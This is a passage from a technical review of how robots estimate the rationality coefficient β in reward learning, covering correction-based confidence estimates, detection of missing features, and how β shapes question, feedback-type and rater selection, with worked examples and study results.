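P(u) proportional to exp(−β × λ × |u|²)

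where λ says how much the person dislikes effort. The rewards from the features cancel out because all these pushes have the same effect, so the robot can estimate β without knowing the weights.

The remaining step is to divide by the total over all these pushes. Let u* be the smallest of them and k the number of action dimensions, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. The method approximates the total with a bell curve centred on u*. The height of the curve is exp(−β × λ × |u*|²), and its width in each dimension is proportional to 1/√β, so the total is proportional to

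exp(−β × λ × |u*|²) / β^(k/2)

Dividing by this and taking logarithms gives, apart from a constant,

ln P(u) = (k/2) × ln β − β × λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)

The first term favours a high β, and the second penalises a high β when the person has wasted effort. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

The table shows the result for k = 7 and λ = 1.

| Squared size of the push | Squared size of the smallest push | β̂ |
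|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 38 | 1.75 |

The first push is nearly as efficient as possible, so the person probably meant to change a known feature. In the second row, a much gentler push would have had the same effect on the known features, so the robot probably lacks the feature the person cares about.

The third push points in the same direction as the first but is twice as strong. If the features respond in proportion to the push, both pushes waste the same share of effort, but β̂ is a quarter as large for the stronger one because the formula uses the absolute difference. A stronger correction can therefore look less explainable than a weaker one in the same direction.

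The bell-curve approximation also overstates β̂ slightly. Fixing the push's effect on one feature leaves only k − 1 directions free, so for a feature that responds in proportion to the push, an exact calculation would have 6 instead of 7 in the numerator. This error multiplies every estimate by the same factor, as does changing λ. Neither matters, because the robot compares β̂ only with earlier estimates that it calculated in the same way.

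### How β̂ changes the update

The next step is to convert β̂ into the probability that the features in the robot's model can explain the push. Bobu and colleagues first tell people which feature to correct and collect their pushes. They calculate β̂ for each push and label the push explainable if the robot's model includes that feature, and unexplainable if it doesn't. They then fit one chi-squared distribution, which allows only positive values, to the β̂ values of the explainable pushes and another to those of the unexplainable ones.

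For a new push, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at its β̂. If it considers both kinds of push equally likely beforehand, then

P(explainable) = explainable height / (explainable height + unexplainable height)

Suppose the heights at β̂ = 7 are 0.10 for explainable pushes and 0.01 for unexplainable ones. The probability that the push is explainable is then 91%. If the heights at β̂ = 0.44 are 0.1 for explainable pushes and 0.9 for unexplainable ones, the probability is 10%.

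This probability scales the update of the weights. The robot works with costs, which are negative rewards, and changes the weights by the rule

new weights = old weights − α × s × change in features

Here α is the step size and s is the robot's probability that the push was explainable, updated to account for how the push changed the features. Earlier methods for learning from corrections set s to 1.

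Suppose a push reduces the arm's total distance from the table by 2, and α is 0.1. The robot then raises its penalty on distance from the table by 0.2 if s = 1, by 0.18 if s = 0.91, and by only 0.02 if s = 0.1. With s = 0.1, the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted, but it learns little that is wrong.

The value of s also depends on a setting ν, which determines how large a feature change the model predicts for an unexplainable push. If ν is close to zero or extremely large, the model gives the observed change almost no probability under the unexplainable hypothesis. Then s is close to 1 and the robot learns from every push, however low β̂ is. The designer has to tune ν on the collected pushes, and Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to do this.

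People often change several features by accident when they push the robot, so the robot estimates β̂ separately for each feature, using a different pair of curves for each. Computation grows only linearly with the number of features.

### Deciding how much to help

Zurek and colleagues use a similar estimate for the robot arm that a person steers from a keyboard. For each known task, the robot calculates how much the person's path so far adds to the lowest possible cost of the task, assuming that the best possible movements follow. With this extra cost called the shortfall, the estimate after t time steps is

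β̂ = t × k / (2 × (shortfall + constant))

The constant comes from a prior on β and keeps the estimate finite when the shortfall is zero. The factor t is there because even a good operator makes more small mistakes over a longer path.

The robot then mixes its own movement with the person's command. The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely task, capped at 100%. With t = 10 and k = 7, if the shortfall and the constant add up to 5, β̂ is 7 and the person keeps 14% of the control. If they add up to 50, β̂ is 0.7 and the person keeps all of it. In the example with the unknown goal, β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so this rule would have left the person in charge.

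The robot also uses low confidence to decide when to expand its hypothesis space. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known task, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a reward for the new task and adds it to its list.

However, this rule gives β̂ = 1 a special meaning, even though the estimate depends on the units of cost. If the cost of a path is its total distance from the goal, measuring in centimetres instead of metres makes the shortfall 100 times larger. If the constant is negligible, a β̂ of 7 becomes 0.07, and the robot stops helping although the person's behaviour has not changed. The designer has to account for this when choosing the units or the rule.

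### One coefficient for each feature

A single β per candidate can't show which part of a demonstration went wrong. A person carrying a cup may keep it perfectly upright but pay no attention to how close it gets to a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own coefficient:

P(trajectory) proportional to exp(sum of β × weight × feature value, over all features)

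If the coefficient for the laptop feature is near 0, every weight on that feature predicts the demonstrations equally well. So the demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

The method looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at 48, 50 and 52 centimetres, the person was probably controlling the distance, but probably not if it passes at 10, 50 and 90 centimetres. To judge what counts as a large variation, the researchers simulate robots that either optimise a feature or ignore it, and fit chi-squared distributions to the variances. The robot then finds the most probable set of neglected features, tells the person what they are and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

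When the robot learns from the combined data, it uses different coefficients for the two sets of demonstrations. It gives the neglected features a low β and the others a high β in the original set, and reverses this in the new set because it had directed the person's attention to the neglected features.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to set a prior before the robot asks the person to compare trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero.

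Both methods require a list of candidate features that already includes everything the person cares about. They can find a listed feature that the person neglected to demonstrate, but not one that the designer left out. A low β under every candidate reward is still the available warning that the list is missing a feature.

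## How well does confidence estimation tell a missing feature from a careless person?

Bobu and colleagues tested this warning on a seven-joint robot arm in three studies, each with 12 different people. They told people what to teach the robot and varied whether the robot had a feature for it, so the studies show how β responds to a missing feature. They didn't ask anyone to be careless, so the only evidence about carelessness comes from mistakes people happened to make.

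### Demonstrations with and without the feature

In the first study, people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had the three features described earlier: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right reward. In the example shown, the most probable β was 100, the highest value available. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still identified the right reward, but the most probable β fell to about 1.

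A few mistakes can lower the estimate of β this much because a high β gives them almost no probability. Suppose two of the 12 demonstrations have rewards 0.5 below that of the best trajectory in the robot's sample of 1,500. At β = 100, each has a log-likelihood of −50 or less, compared with −7.3 at β = 0, where the person picks from the sample at random. Together, the two lower the total log-likelihood by at least 85 relative to random choice. The other ten, even if perfect, raise it by at most 73, so β = 100 fits the full set worse than β = 0.

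When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every candidate reward. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest values of β. The same people had shown the robot how to avoid the laptop, so general clumsiness doesn't explain the difference between the tasks.

Still, one low β is weak evidence of a missing feature. Suppose a robot treats every demonstration without high confidence as a warning, 10% of tasks involve a missing feature, and those tasks always produce a warning. If 2 in 12 demonstrations of known features also produce one, only 40% of warnings come from tasks with a missing feature. If the robot requires warnings from two people on the same task, and people's mistakes are independent, this rises to 80%. The real false-alarm rate could be very different from 2 in 12, since that result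 is compatible with rates from about 2% to 48%.

### Two failures

Bobu and colleagues also asked people to keep the cup away from their body from a different starting position. Some people took a route that happened to keep the cup well away from the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop. Others took the shortest route that avoided their body, and β stayed low. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than for a known feature, but it still favoured the laptop reward.

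The strength of this false signal depends on the correlation between the missing feature and the known one. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 across the sampled trajectories, as in the earlier bell-curve example, and a demonstration scores 2 above average on the missing feature. If the correlation is r, the demonstration scores about 2r above average on the known feature, so the robot estimates a β of about 2r. At r = 0.05, the estimate is 0.1, low enough for the robot to detect the problem. At r = 0.9, the estimate is 1.8, and no threshold could reliably separate that from the 2 it would estimate if the person had been demonstrating the known feature.

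The opposite failure occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, even though the robot had a feature for this. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path drops to the table at once and then runs along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, and after a single demonstration no candidate reward was clearly more probable than the others. Using all 12 demonstrations together, the robot gave a high probability to the right reward, with a fairly high β.

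Bobu and colleagues describe this as a feature that people find hard to demonstrate. But the demonstrations are also consistent with people preferring a smooth descent, which the robot's feature didn't quite describe.

### Pushes on a moving arm

In the study of corrections, people pushed the arm once while it followed a fixed path, to change its distance from the table, its distance from a person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β̂ for each push under different lists of known features, so the same push could count as explainable under one list and unexplainable under another.

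β̂ was higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and this value means that explainability accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. The groups may be easier to tell apart than this suggests, because a few very efficient pushes can have enormous values of β̂, which inflate the variation. On the other hand, the p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the same pushes entered the analysis under several lists.

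Unexplainable pushes mostly had β̂ near 0, while β̂ for explainable pushes varied widely. A high β̂ is therefore better evidence that the robot knows the feature than a low β̂ is evidence that the feature is missing. The unexplainable pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would learn preferences nobody meant to express.

### Does estimating β improve learning?

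The user study compared a robot that used a fixed β with one that estimated β̂ from each push. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair but not in the other. The researchers showed people the path they should teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

They measured regret as the difference in feature values between the desired path and the robot's actual path. They also measured the total distance the robot's weights moved during learning, which is large when the weights swing back and forth.

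| | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Movement of the weights | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The result for known features is encouraging, but a high p-value doesn't prove that estimating β is harmless. Showing this would require a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss stays below a chosen limit.

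People noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). For example, they felt less often that they had to undo their own corrections. They didn't rate the robot differently on completing the task (p = 0.348) or understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This makes sense because a robot without the feature can't learn the preference under either method.

The test was also easier than real use would be. The robot judged each push using curves the researchers had fitted to the earlier group's pushes, which included corrections to the table distance and the cup's angle. The robot therefore had examples of how pushes look when these features are missing, which a designer wouldn't have for a feature they never thought of.

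### Three explanations for a low coefficient

A low β can result from carelessness, a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice model. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic operator pursuing a known goal may seem to be pursuing a new one.

Suppose a learner knows only about floor area and shows three tenants the same ten pairs of flats, with a reward gap of 1 in each pair. Every tenant picks the larger flat six times, so the best-fitting β is 0.41 for all three. The learner then shows them the pairs again, with the order of the flats reversed.

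| Tenant | Why they picked the larger flat six times | Picks the same flat again |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Wants space but makes random mistakes | 52% of the time |
| Wants light | The larger flat was brighter in six pairs | Always |
| Takes the first acceptable flat | The larger flat came first in six pairs | Never |

Asking more questions would help with the careless tenant, and adding a brightness feature would help with the tenant who wants light. For the tenant who takes the first acceptable flat, the learner needs a different choice model.

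### Tests that could separate them

Repeating a question is harder when someone is guiding a heavy robot arm than when they are answering a survey, so the designer can instead compare the person's β with their β on tasks that the robot is known to model well. If someone has a β of 10 when avoiding a laptop and 0.1 on a new task, a missing feature is more likely than sudden carelessness. Both estimates must use the same reward scale and trajectory sampling method. The tasks must also be similarly difficult, because a feature that is hard to demonstrate will make a careful person look careless.

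The direction of the errors also helps distinguish a missing feature from a careless person. Suppose each of 12 demonstrations strays 10 centimetres sideways from the best path the robot's features can explain. If each person is equally likely to stray left or right, the deviations will partly cancel, and their average will typically be about 3 centimetres. If everyone strays to the same side to keep away from a person the robot doesn't model, the average will be 10 centimetres.

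If people consistently stray in the same direction, carelessness is unlikely, but they could share a habit, such as lowering a cup gradually. Changing the scene can distinguish a habit from a missing feature. If the unmodelled person moves to the other side of the table, people who are avoiding them will stray the other way, while people acting out of habit will move as before.

The designer could also collect another type of feedback by asking people to choose between two finished paths, one that drops straight to the table and one that descends gradually. People who prefer the straight drop probably just found it hard to demonstrate. If they prefer the gradual descent, the table feature doesn't describe what they want.

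More varied input is the main remedy for correlated features, but moving a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from everything near the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) instead lets the person move the laptop while the arm repeats the same path. Since nothing else changes position, the laptop must be the reason for the edit.

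The researchers tested four neural-network models on a scene with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of the models learned to associate the cost with the laptop alone when the researchers taught them by moving the robot's arm, but one learned roughly the right feature when they moved the laptop instead. That model received each object's position relative to the robot's hand as an input, so it still depended on some hand design. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so we don't know whether other people's edits would be as clear.

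The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues had 12 people give new demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, or after hearing which feature it was unsure about. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people were told the feature, but got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot's attempt.

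The explanation helped mainly because the learner used it to choose which coefficients to use. When the researchers gave every feature the same coefficient, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after the explanation. When they used the feature-specific coefficients in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. They had told everyone at the start that all the features mattered, so the study doesn't show whether asking people can distinguish those who overlooked a feature from those who don't care about it.

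### Why more candidate rewards make detection harder

Adding features to avoid missing one also gives the robot more ways to explain any input by chance. Suppose the robot has d unrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 across the sampled trajectories. A demonstration that has nothing to do with them will still score about 1 above or below average on each. The best-fitting weights point in the direction of these chance scores, so the demonstration scores about √d above average under those weights, and the robot estimates a β of about √d.

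This apparent β is about 1.7 with three features and 10 with 100 features, which is far above the value of 2 in the earlier example of a person demonstrating a known feature. Averaging over n unrelated demonstrations reduces it to about √(d/n), so bringing it down to 1 takes about as many demonstrations as there are features.

Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting misspecification in flexible hypothesis spaces. Almost any single demonstration fits some wrong reward, and only a large and varied set of demonstrations can rule out all the wrong rewards. The problem is worst for a neural network that calculates the reward directly from the positions of the robot and the objects, because it can fit a few demonstrations in a huge number of ways.

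The designer can guard against chance fits by learning the reward from half of the demonstrations and estimating β on the rest. A chance fit will usually disappear in the second half. A correlated feature will still pass this test if all the demonstrations come from the same scene, so the second half should come from a different scene.

### What the robot can do next

The right response depends partly on how much harm a false alarm would do. When a person is steering the robot, a false alarm does little harm because the robot only stops helping. Zurek and colleagues tested this response with 11 people, comparing their method with an existing one that helped more as the robot's arm approached a known goal.

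When people wanted something the robot didn't know, such as reaching a new goal or pouring from a cup, the confidence-based robot led to less error (p = 0.005) and less effort (p = 0.0005) than the existing method. It did about as well as no assistance, because it mostly left people in control. When the robot knew the goal, it passed a non-inferiority test against the existing method.

People then gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the robot learned a neural-network cost from them. People needed fewer key presses with the learned costs than without help. The robot could also estimate β̂ for these costs, so the method isn't limited to hand-written rewards. However, the designer still has to fix the scale of the network's output before comparing values of β̂.

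False alarms do more harm when the robot discards what it has already learned. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues found that wrongly classifying a well-demonstrated feature as neglected made the learned reward worse until the person's answers to new questions replaced the lost information. In their 12-person user study, they gave the robot the correct classification, so they didn't measure how often such mistakes happen or how much they matter with real people.

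In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person to demonstrate the missing feature if β̂ for a correction is below a threshold. The person gives several feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

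A neural network then learns a value for each position of the arm. Training compares positions using the Bradley–Terry model, on the assumption that the value falls along each trace. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 such comparisons. Further comparisons encourage the starting points to have similar values, and likewise the end points. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

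In three tasks on a real robot arm, this method learned more accurate rewards than a neural network trained on full demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. One reason is that a trace shows one feature, while a demonstration has to show both which features matter and how to trade them off. Traces also cover bad positions, such as directly above the laptop, which good demonstrations avoid.

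Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features led to better rewards than the network trained on an expert's demonstrations. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The experiments also assumed that a feature was missing. A robot that mistook carelessness for a missing feature would ask for traces of a feature that doesn't exist.

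*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases where a person teaches each feature separately before the robot learns how to combine them. The robot then doesn't need a low β to prompt the teaching, but the person has to know in advance which features matter.

Even with traces, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. They therefore used only one kind of input for each feature.

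*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) replaces the threshold on β with a language model. The person says what is wrong, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and GPT-4o checks whether the robot's existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, GPT-4o names a new feature and writes code to calculate it. The system can also broaden a feature, such as from laptops to all electronics, or remove an irrelevant one.

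These edits address different problems that can all produce a low β. In the paper's simulations, a method that could only add features achieved a normalised reward of 1.00, the best possible, when the robot needed a new feature, but only 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. A spoken complaint is also much harder to mistake for carelessness than a clumsy push. But the language model outputs only a yes or no on whether the features are sufficient, with no measure of confidence, and the person has to know what is bothering them and say it.

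## How does the coefficient affect which question to ask, whom to ask and how fast learning goes?

Every answer takes up a person's time. How much an answer teaches the learner depends on β, the question and who answers it.

### How much one answer is worth

Suppose a learner knows the size of the gap between two options but not which option is better. When the rater picks the better one, the learner's log-odds on the truth rise by β × gap. When the rater picks the worse one, they fall by the same amount. If p is the probability of a right answer, one answer therefore adds on average

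β × gap × (2p − 1) = β × gap × tanh(β × gap / 2)

On close pairs this is roughly (β × gap)² / 2, so a learner needs about four times as many answers if β is half as large. On easy pairs it is roughly β × gap, and one or two answers are usually enough. The table shows how many answers it takes for the average log-odds to reach 3.0, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1.

| β × gap | Rater is right | Log-odds added per answer | Answers needed |
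|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.020 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.079 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.30 | 10 |
| 1.6 | 83% | 1.06 | 3 |
| 3.2 | 96% | 2.95 | 1 |

A learner that stops once the odds reach 20 to 1 in either direction needs slightly fewer answers because it sometimes stops on the wrong option. It needs about 37 answers at β × gap = 0.4 and about 136 at 0.2.

The general bounds that Freedman and colleagues give on the number of questions don't hold as stated. Their upper bound is r × (1 − p) / (p × κ), where r is the number of right answers the learner needs, p is the rater's accuracy on the hardest pair and κ is the desired confidence. With r = 10, p = 0.9 and κ = 0.95, the learner would need at most 1.2 questions, but getting ten right answers takes at least ten questions. In their proof, they count the wrong answers given before the last right one instead of the questions. With the same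 p and κ, their lower bound is negative.

### Choosing the question

A learner that picks its own questions can look for the largest information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues define it as the expected KL divergence between the learner's beliefs after and before the answer. They then rewrite it in a form that is easier to calculate, which amounts to

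information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer under each candidate reward

Uncertainty here means entropy. If one of two answers has probability p, the entropy in bits is −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when the answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

The subtraction guards against random raters. A rater with β = 0 answers at random, so knowing the reward wouldn't help the learner predict the answers, and the information gain is 0. A learner that instead chose the questions whose answers were hardest to predict could direct all its questions to such a rater.

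The assumed coefficient β̂ affects both which question the learner chooses and how it interprets the answer. Suppose a learner has two equally probable hypotheses about what a tenant wants. Under one, a bright flat beats a large one by 1, and a renovated flat beats a shabby one by 5. Under the other, the large flat beats the bright one by 1, and the renovated flat beats the shabby one by only 0.5. The table gives the information gain, in bits, from each question.

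| Question | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bright or large? | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Renovated or shabby? | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the true β is 5 but the learner assumes 1, it asks about renovation. The tenant almost always picks the renovated flat under both candidates, so the learner learns almost nothing from the answer, whereas the other question would have nearly determined which candidate was right. The advice to underestimate β is therefore less safe for a learner that picks its own questions.

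If the true β is 1 but the learner assumes 5, it asks whether the tenant prefers the bright flat or the large one. This question is almost as good as the best one, so choosing it does little harm. Most of the harm comes later, when the learner gives the answer too much weight, as it would if the questions were fixed.

### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are reliable. A demonstration can reveal more because the person picks one course of action out of a huge number instead of one out of two. In simulations where both types of feedback had the same β, demonstrations had the highest information gain at high β, but comparisons had the advantage at low β.

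The size of the choice set explains this. Suppose a robot is learning which of 100 shelves a person wants a box on, and has narrowed the answer down to eight. The right shelf has a reward of 1 and the other 99 have a reward of 0. In a demonstration, the person puts the box on any of the 100 shelves. In a comparison, the robot asks the person to choose between two of the eight.

| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
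|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 bits | 0.040 bits |
| 2 | 0.086 bits | 0.118 bits |
| 5 | 1.64 bits | 0.24 bits |

At β = 1, the person puts the box on one of the 92 irrelevant shelves 90% of the time, which gives the robot almost no information. The comparison excludes those shelves in advance. At β = 5, the person puts the box on the right shelf 60% of the time, and a single demonstration can identify the right one of the eight candidates. The comparison can never provide more than 0.25 bits, because in six cases out of eight neither of its shelves is the right one. If the room had only the eight candidate shelves, the demonstration would provide 0.12 bits at β = 1, more than the comparison.

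Ghosal and colleagues use a more elaborate example with the same two effects. Extra uninformative options make a demonstration less useful when β is low, and extra unknowns make a comparison more likely to be about something irrelevant. With only one unknown, comparisons are better than demonstrations at every β.

They then let a learner choose between demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands, and gave it either the correct coefficients or a default value at each of the two steps. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands, and the default was 1 for all three. In that test, using the correct values to choose questions made a bigger difference than using them at the other step. The default understated how reliable the comparisons were, so the learner asked for too few of them.

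In another test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands, and the default was 10. The correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing what to ask for. Even with the default, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were. In a third test, the default again overestimated every coefficient, but comparisons were the best choice, and using the default did substantial harm both when choosing what to ask for and when interpreting the answers.

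Ghosal and colleagues conclude that no fixed strategy for choosing feedback types is safe, including the popular one of starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons. Their seven-person study, where a fitted β helped most when the learner could choose the feedback type, is consistent with this. But they acknowledge ignoring the time and effort each type takes. If placing the box took ten times as long as answering a comparison, comparisons would give more information per minute even at β = 5.

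### When a less reliable rater is more useful

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable rater is often more informative than the most reliable one available. As with the three professors earlier, only a rater's mistakes reveal how large the gap in value between two options is.

Whether this matters depends on what the learner still has to learn. The table compares two cases. In the first, the learner has to determine whether A is better or worse than B by 1. In the second, A is already known to be better, and the learner has to determine whether the gap is 1 or 3. In each case, the two possibilities are equally likely.

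| β | Which option is better? | How large is the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.035 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.072 bits |
| 2 | 0.47 bits | 0.055 bits |
| 5 | 0.94 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Perfect rater | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A higher β is always better for learning the order, but the best β for learning the size of the gap is about 1.25. At a β of 5, the rater picks A almost every time whichever gap is the true one, so the answer reveals little about the gap's size. More generally, how precisely an answer measures a gap depends on β² × p × (1 − p). For a given gap, this is largest when β × gap is about 2.4, as in calibration, so the smaller the gap, the more reliable the best rater for measuring it.

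Barnett and colleagues describe the same pattern for a learner whose belief about a gap follows a bell curve. A high β is best when the curve is very wide or when it is centred on zero, meaning the learner doesn't know which option is better. Once the curve is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, a rater with a β around 1 can be more informative.

The size of the gap between scores matters when a decision involves a trade-off. In the paper-recommendation example from Freedman and colleagues, the system recommends conferences with different mixes of papers. ICLR has 80% applications and 20% theory, while ICML has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks. If applications, benchmarks and theory score 8, 5 and 1, the average paper scores 6.6 at ICLR and 5.6 at ICML, so ICLR is the better choice. If applications score only 6, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML is better. The three kinds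 of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a professor who always picks the higher-scoring of two papers would give the same answers in both, and those answers can't help the system choose a conference.

### Selecting raters by expected error

Barnett and colleagues use this to choose raters. At each step, the system draws a random pair of items, works out for each rater how wrong its beliefs would be on average after that rater's answer, and asks the rater with the lowest expected error. They tried two measures of error. The first is the squared distance between the believed and true weights. The second is log loss, which is lower when the system gives the true weights a higher probability. Minimising expected log loss is the same as maximising information gain.

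They warn against another common criterion, volume removal. An answer multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that answer, and volume removal measures how much total probability is lost before the learner rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They object that a larger β removes more volume without necessarily making the beliefs more accurate. This holds if an answer lowers the probabilities of only the candidates that disagree with it.

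If the learner uses the Boltzmann formula as it stands, volume removal is misleading in a different way. The volume that remains after an answer equals the probability the learner gave that answer beforehand. When the learner has no idea which option is better, half the volume disappears whatever β is, so a random rater scores as well as a perfect one. When it already leans towards A, the random rater scores best, because their answer is the hardest to predict.

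In their simulation, 21 raters with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4 compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs of 100 questions each. Both versions of the method beat always asking the most reliable rater, asking a random one and always asking one with β = 1. The β of the best rater to ask fell as learning went on. At first the system asked reliable raters to find out which restaurants were better, and later it asked less reliable ones to find out by how much.

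The units in this simulation make even raters with a low β accurate. The weights ranged from −10 to 10, and cleanliness and spiciness from 1 to 10. If the features entered the formula unscaled, two restaurants typically differed in reward by about 30. A rater with β = 0.2 would be right 99.8% of the time on such a pair, so almost all the raters would have been close to perfect on typical questions.

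Part of the advantage may also be irrelevant to recommending restaurants. Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged, but both measures of error penalise a wrong overall size. If the restaurants vary enough, a perfect rater can reveal the ratios between the weights, because each choice shows which trade-offs the rater accepts. An imperfect rater is needed only to learn the overall size of the weights. Barnett and colleagues didn't measure how good the resulting recommendations were.

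They also prove that the beliefs converge to the true weights as the number of random questions grows without limit, provided each rater's β is positive and finite. The theorem holds however the system chooses among the raters, so only the simulation provides evidence that active selection is faster.

### Paying for answers

Reliable raters often charge more. On close pairs, the value of an answer grows with the square of β, so a rater with half the coefficient is worth about a quarter of the pay. For example, reaching the 20-to-1 level takes about 38 answers from an expert with β × gap = 0.4, which cost €152 at €4 each, or 150 answers from a novice with β × gap = 0.2, which cost €150 at €1 each.

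Freedman and colleagues add costs like these to a problem in which the system must also decide when to stop asking. At each step it either acts, for example by recommending a conference, or pays a rater to compare two items. It never observes the reward from acting, so it can learn what items are worth only by asking raters. Their method plans several steps ahead by simulating possible futures, whereas Barnett and colleagues' method looks only one answer ahead.

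On 20 versions of the paper-recommendation problem, the planner earned more than methods that asked questions only during a fixed initial period. It asked less at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout. It also estimated the papers' scores more accurately.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of good timing. The fixed-period methods relied on the professor with β = 0.01, who is right only slightly more than half the time, and their longest initial period was 200 steps. The planner could ask the professor with β = 50 whenever it wanted. The researchers also tested a variant of the planner that decided when to ask but got a random professor each time, which is a fairer test of the choice of rater. This variant earned less and usually failed to identify the best conference.

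When the professors charged more, the planner asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its overall performance fell only slightly.

In the simulated vaccine trial, the system could vaccinate a patient, leave one unvaccinated or pay for a test. The planner and a method that picked treatments at random without testing both earned high rewards, but of the two, only the planner identified the best vaccine. The methods with a fixed testing period also identified it, but they used many more tests.

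The random method earned slightly more than the planner on average. Each test used up a step in which the system could have treated a patient for an expected reward of between 5 and 7.5. The tests' prices were much smaller, at 0.006 for a symptom survey, 0.21 for an antigen test and 0.31 for a PCR test. Including the lost step, a PCR test cost at most 6% more than a survey, so the trial gives little evidence about whether the planner can weigh price against accuracy.

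### Selecting raters when β is unknown

Barnett and colleagues assume that every rater's β is known. Freedman and colleagues estimate each rater's β beforehand from the raters' answers to a shared question. They mention that the planner could treat β as another unknown and estimate it along the way, but this would make planning much harder.

Uncertainty about β matters more for measuring how much better one option is than for finding which of the two is better. Finding the better option only requires knowing that the rater leans towards it. Measuring the gap means converting an error rate into a distance, so any error in β̂ rescales the result. Barnett and colleagues' surprising result therefore depends on accurate coefficients for unreliable raters. These can take thousands of answers to estimate, as the calibration section showed for the professor with β = 0.01.

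Selection can also make an early misjudgement permanent. Suppose a system gives each rater five test questions. About 11% of raters for whom β × gap = 2 on each question will get three or fewer right and look much worse than they are. If the system then always asks whoever has the highest estimate, it may never ask these raters again and so never correct their estimates. It can avoid this by occasionally asking raters whose coefficients are still uncertain.

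### Raters with different expertise

A doctor may judge medical answers well and music recommendations badly. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore makes each rater's β depend on the question. The paper simulates four specialists, each with a high β for one kind of behaviour, and uses their comparisons to train agents on two standard control tasks. The table gives the average reward after training.

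| Choice of rater | Choice of question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 | 259 |
| Highest β | Reward models disagree | 756 | 890 |
| Highest β | Behaviours are similar | 580 | 950 |
| Highest β | Both criteria combined | 794 | 939 |

Asking the specialist with the highest β helped a great deal on the walking task. On the pole task, the results varied so much across the five runs per method that the improvement could be due to chance.

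The choice of question matters because every rater has a low β when the two behaviours being compared fall within different specialists' fields. Comparing similar behaviours avoids this, but they may also be close in value, so the comparison may reveal little. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suspect that this is why choosing comparisons by similarity alone did worse on the pole task.

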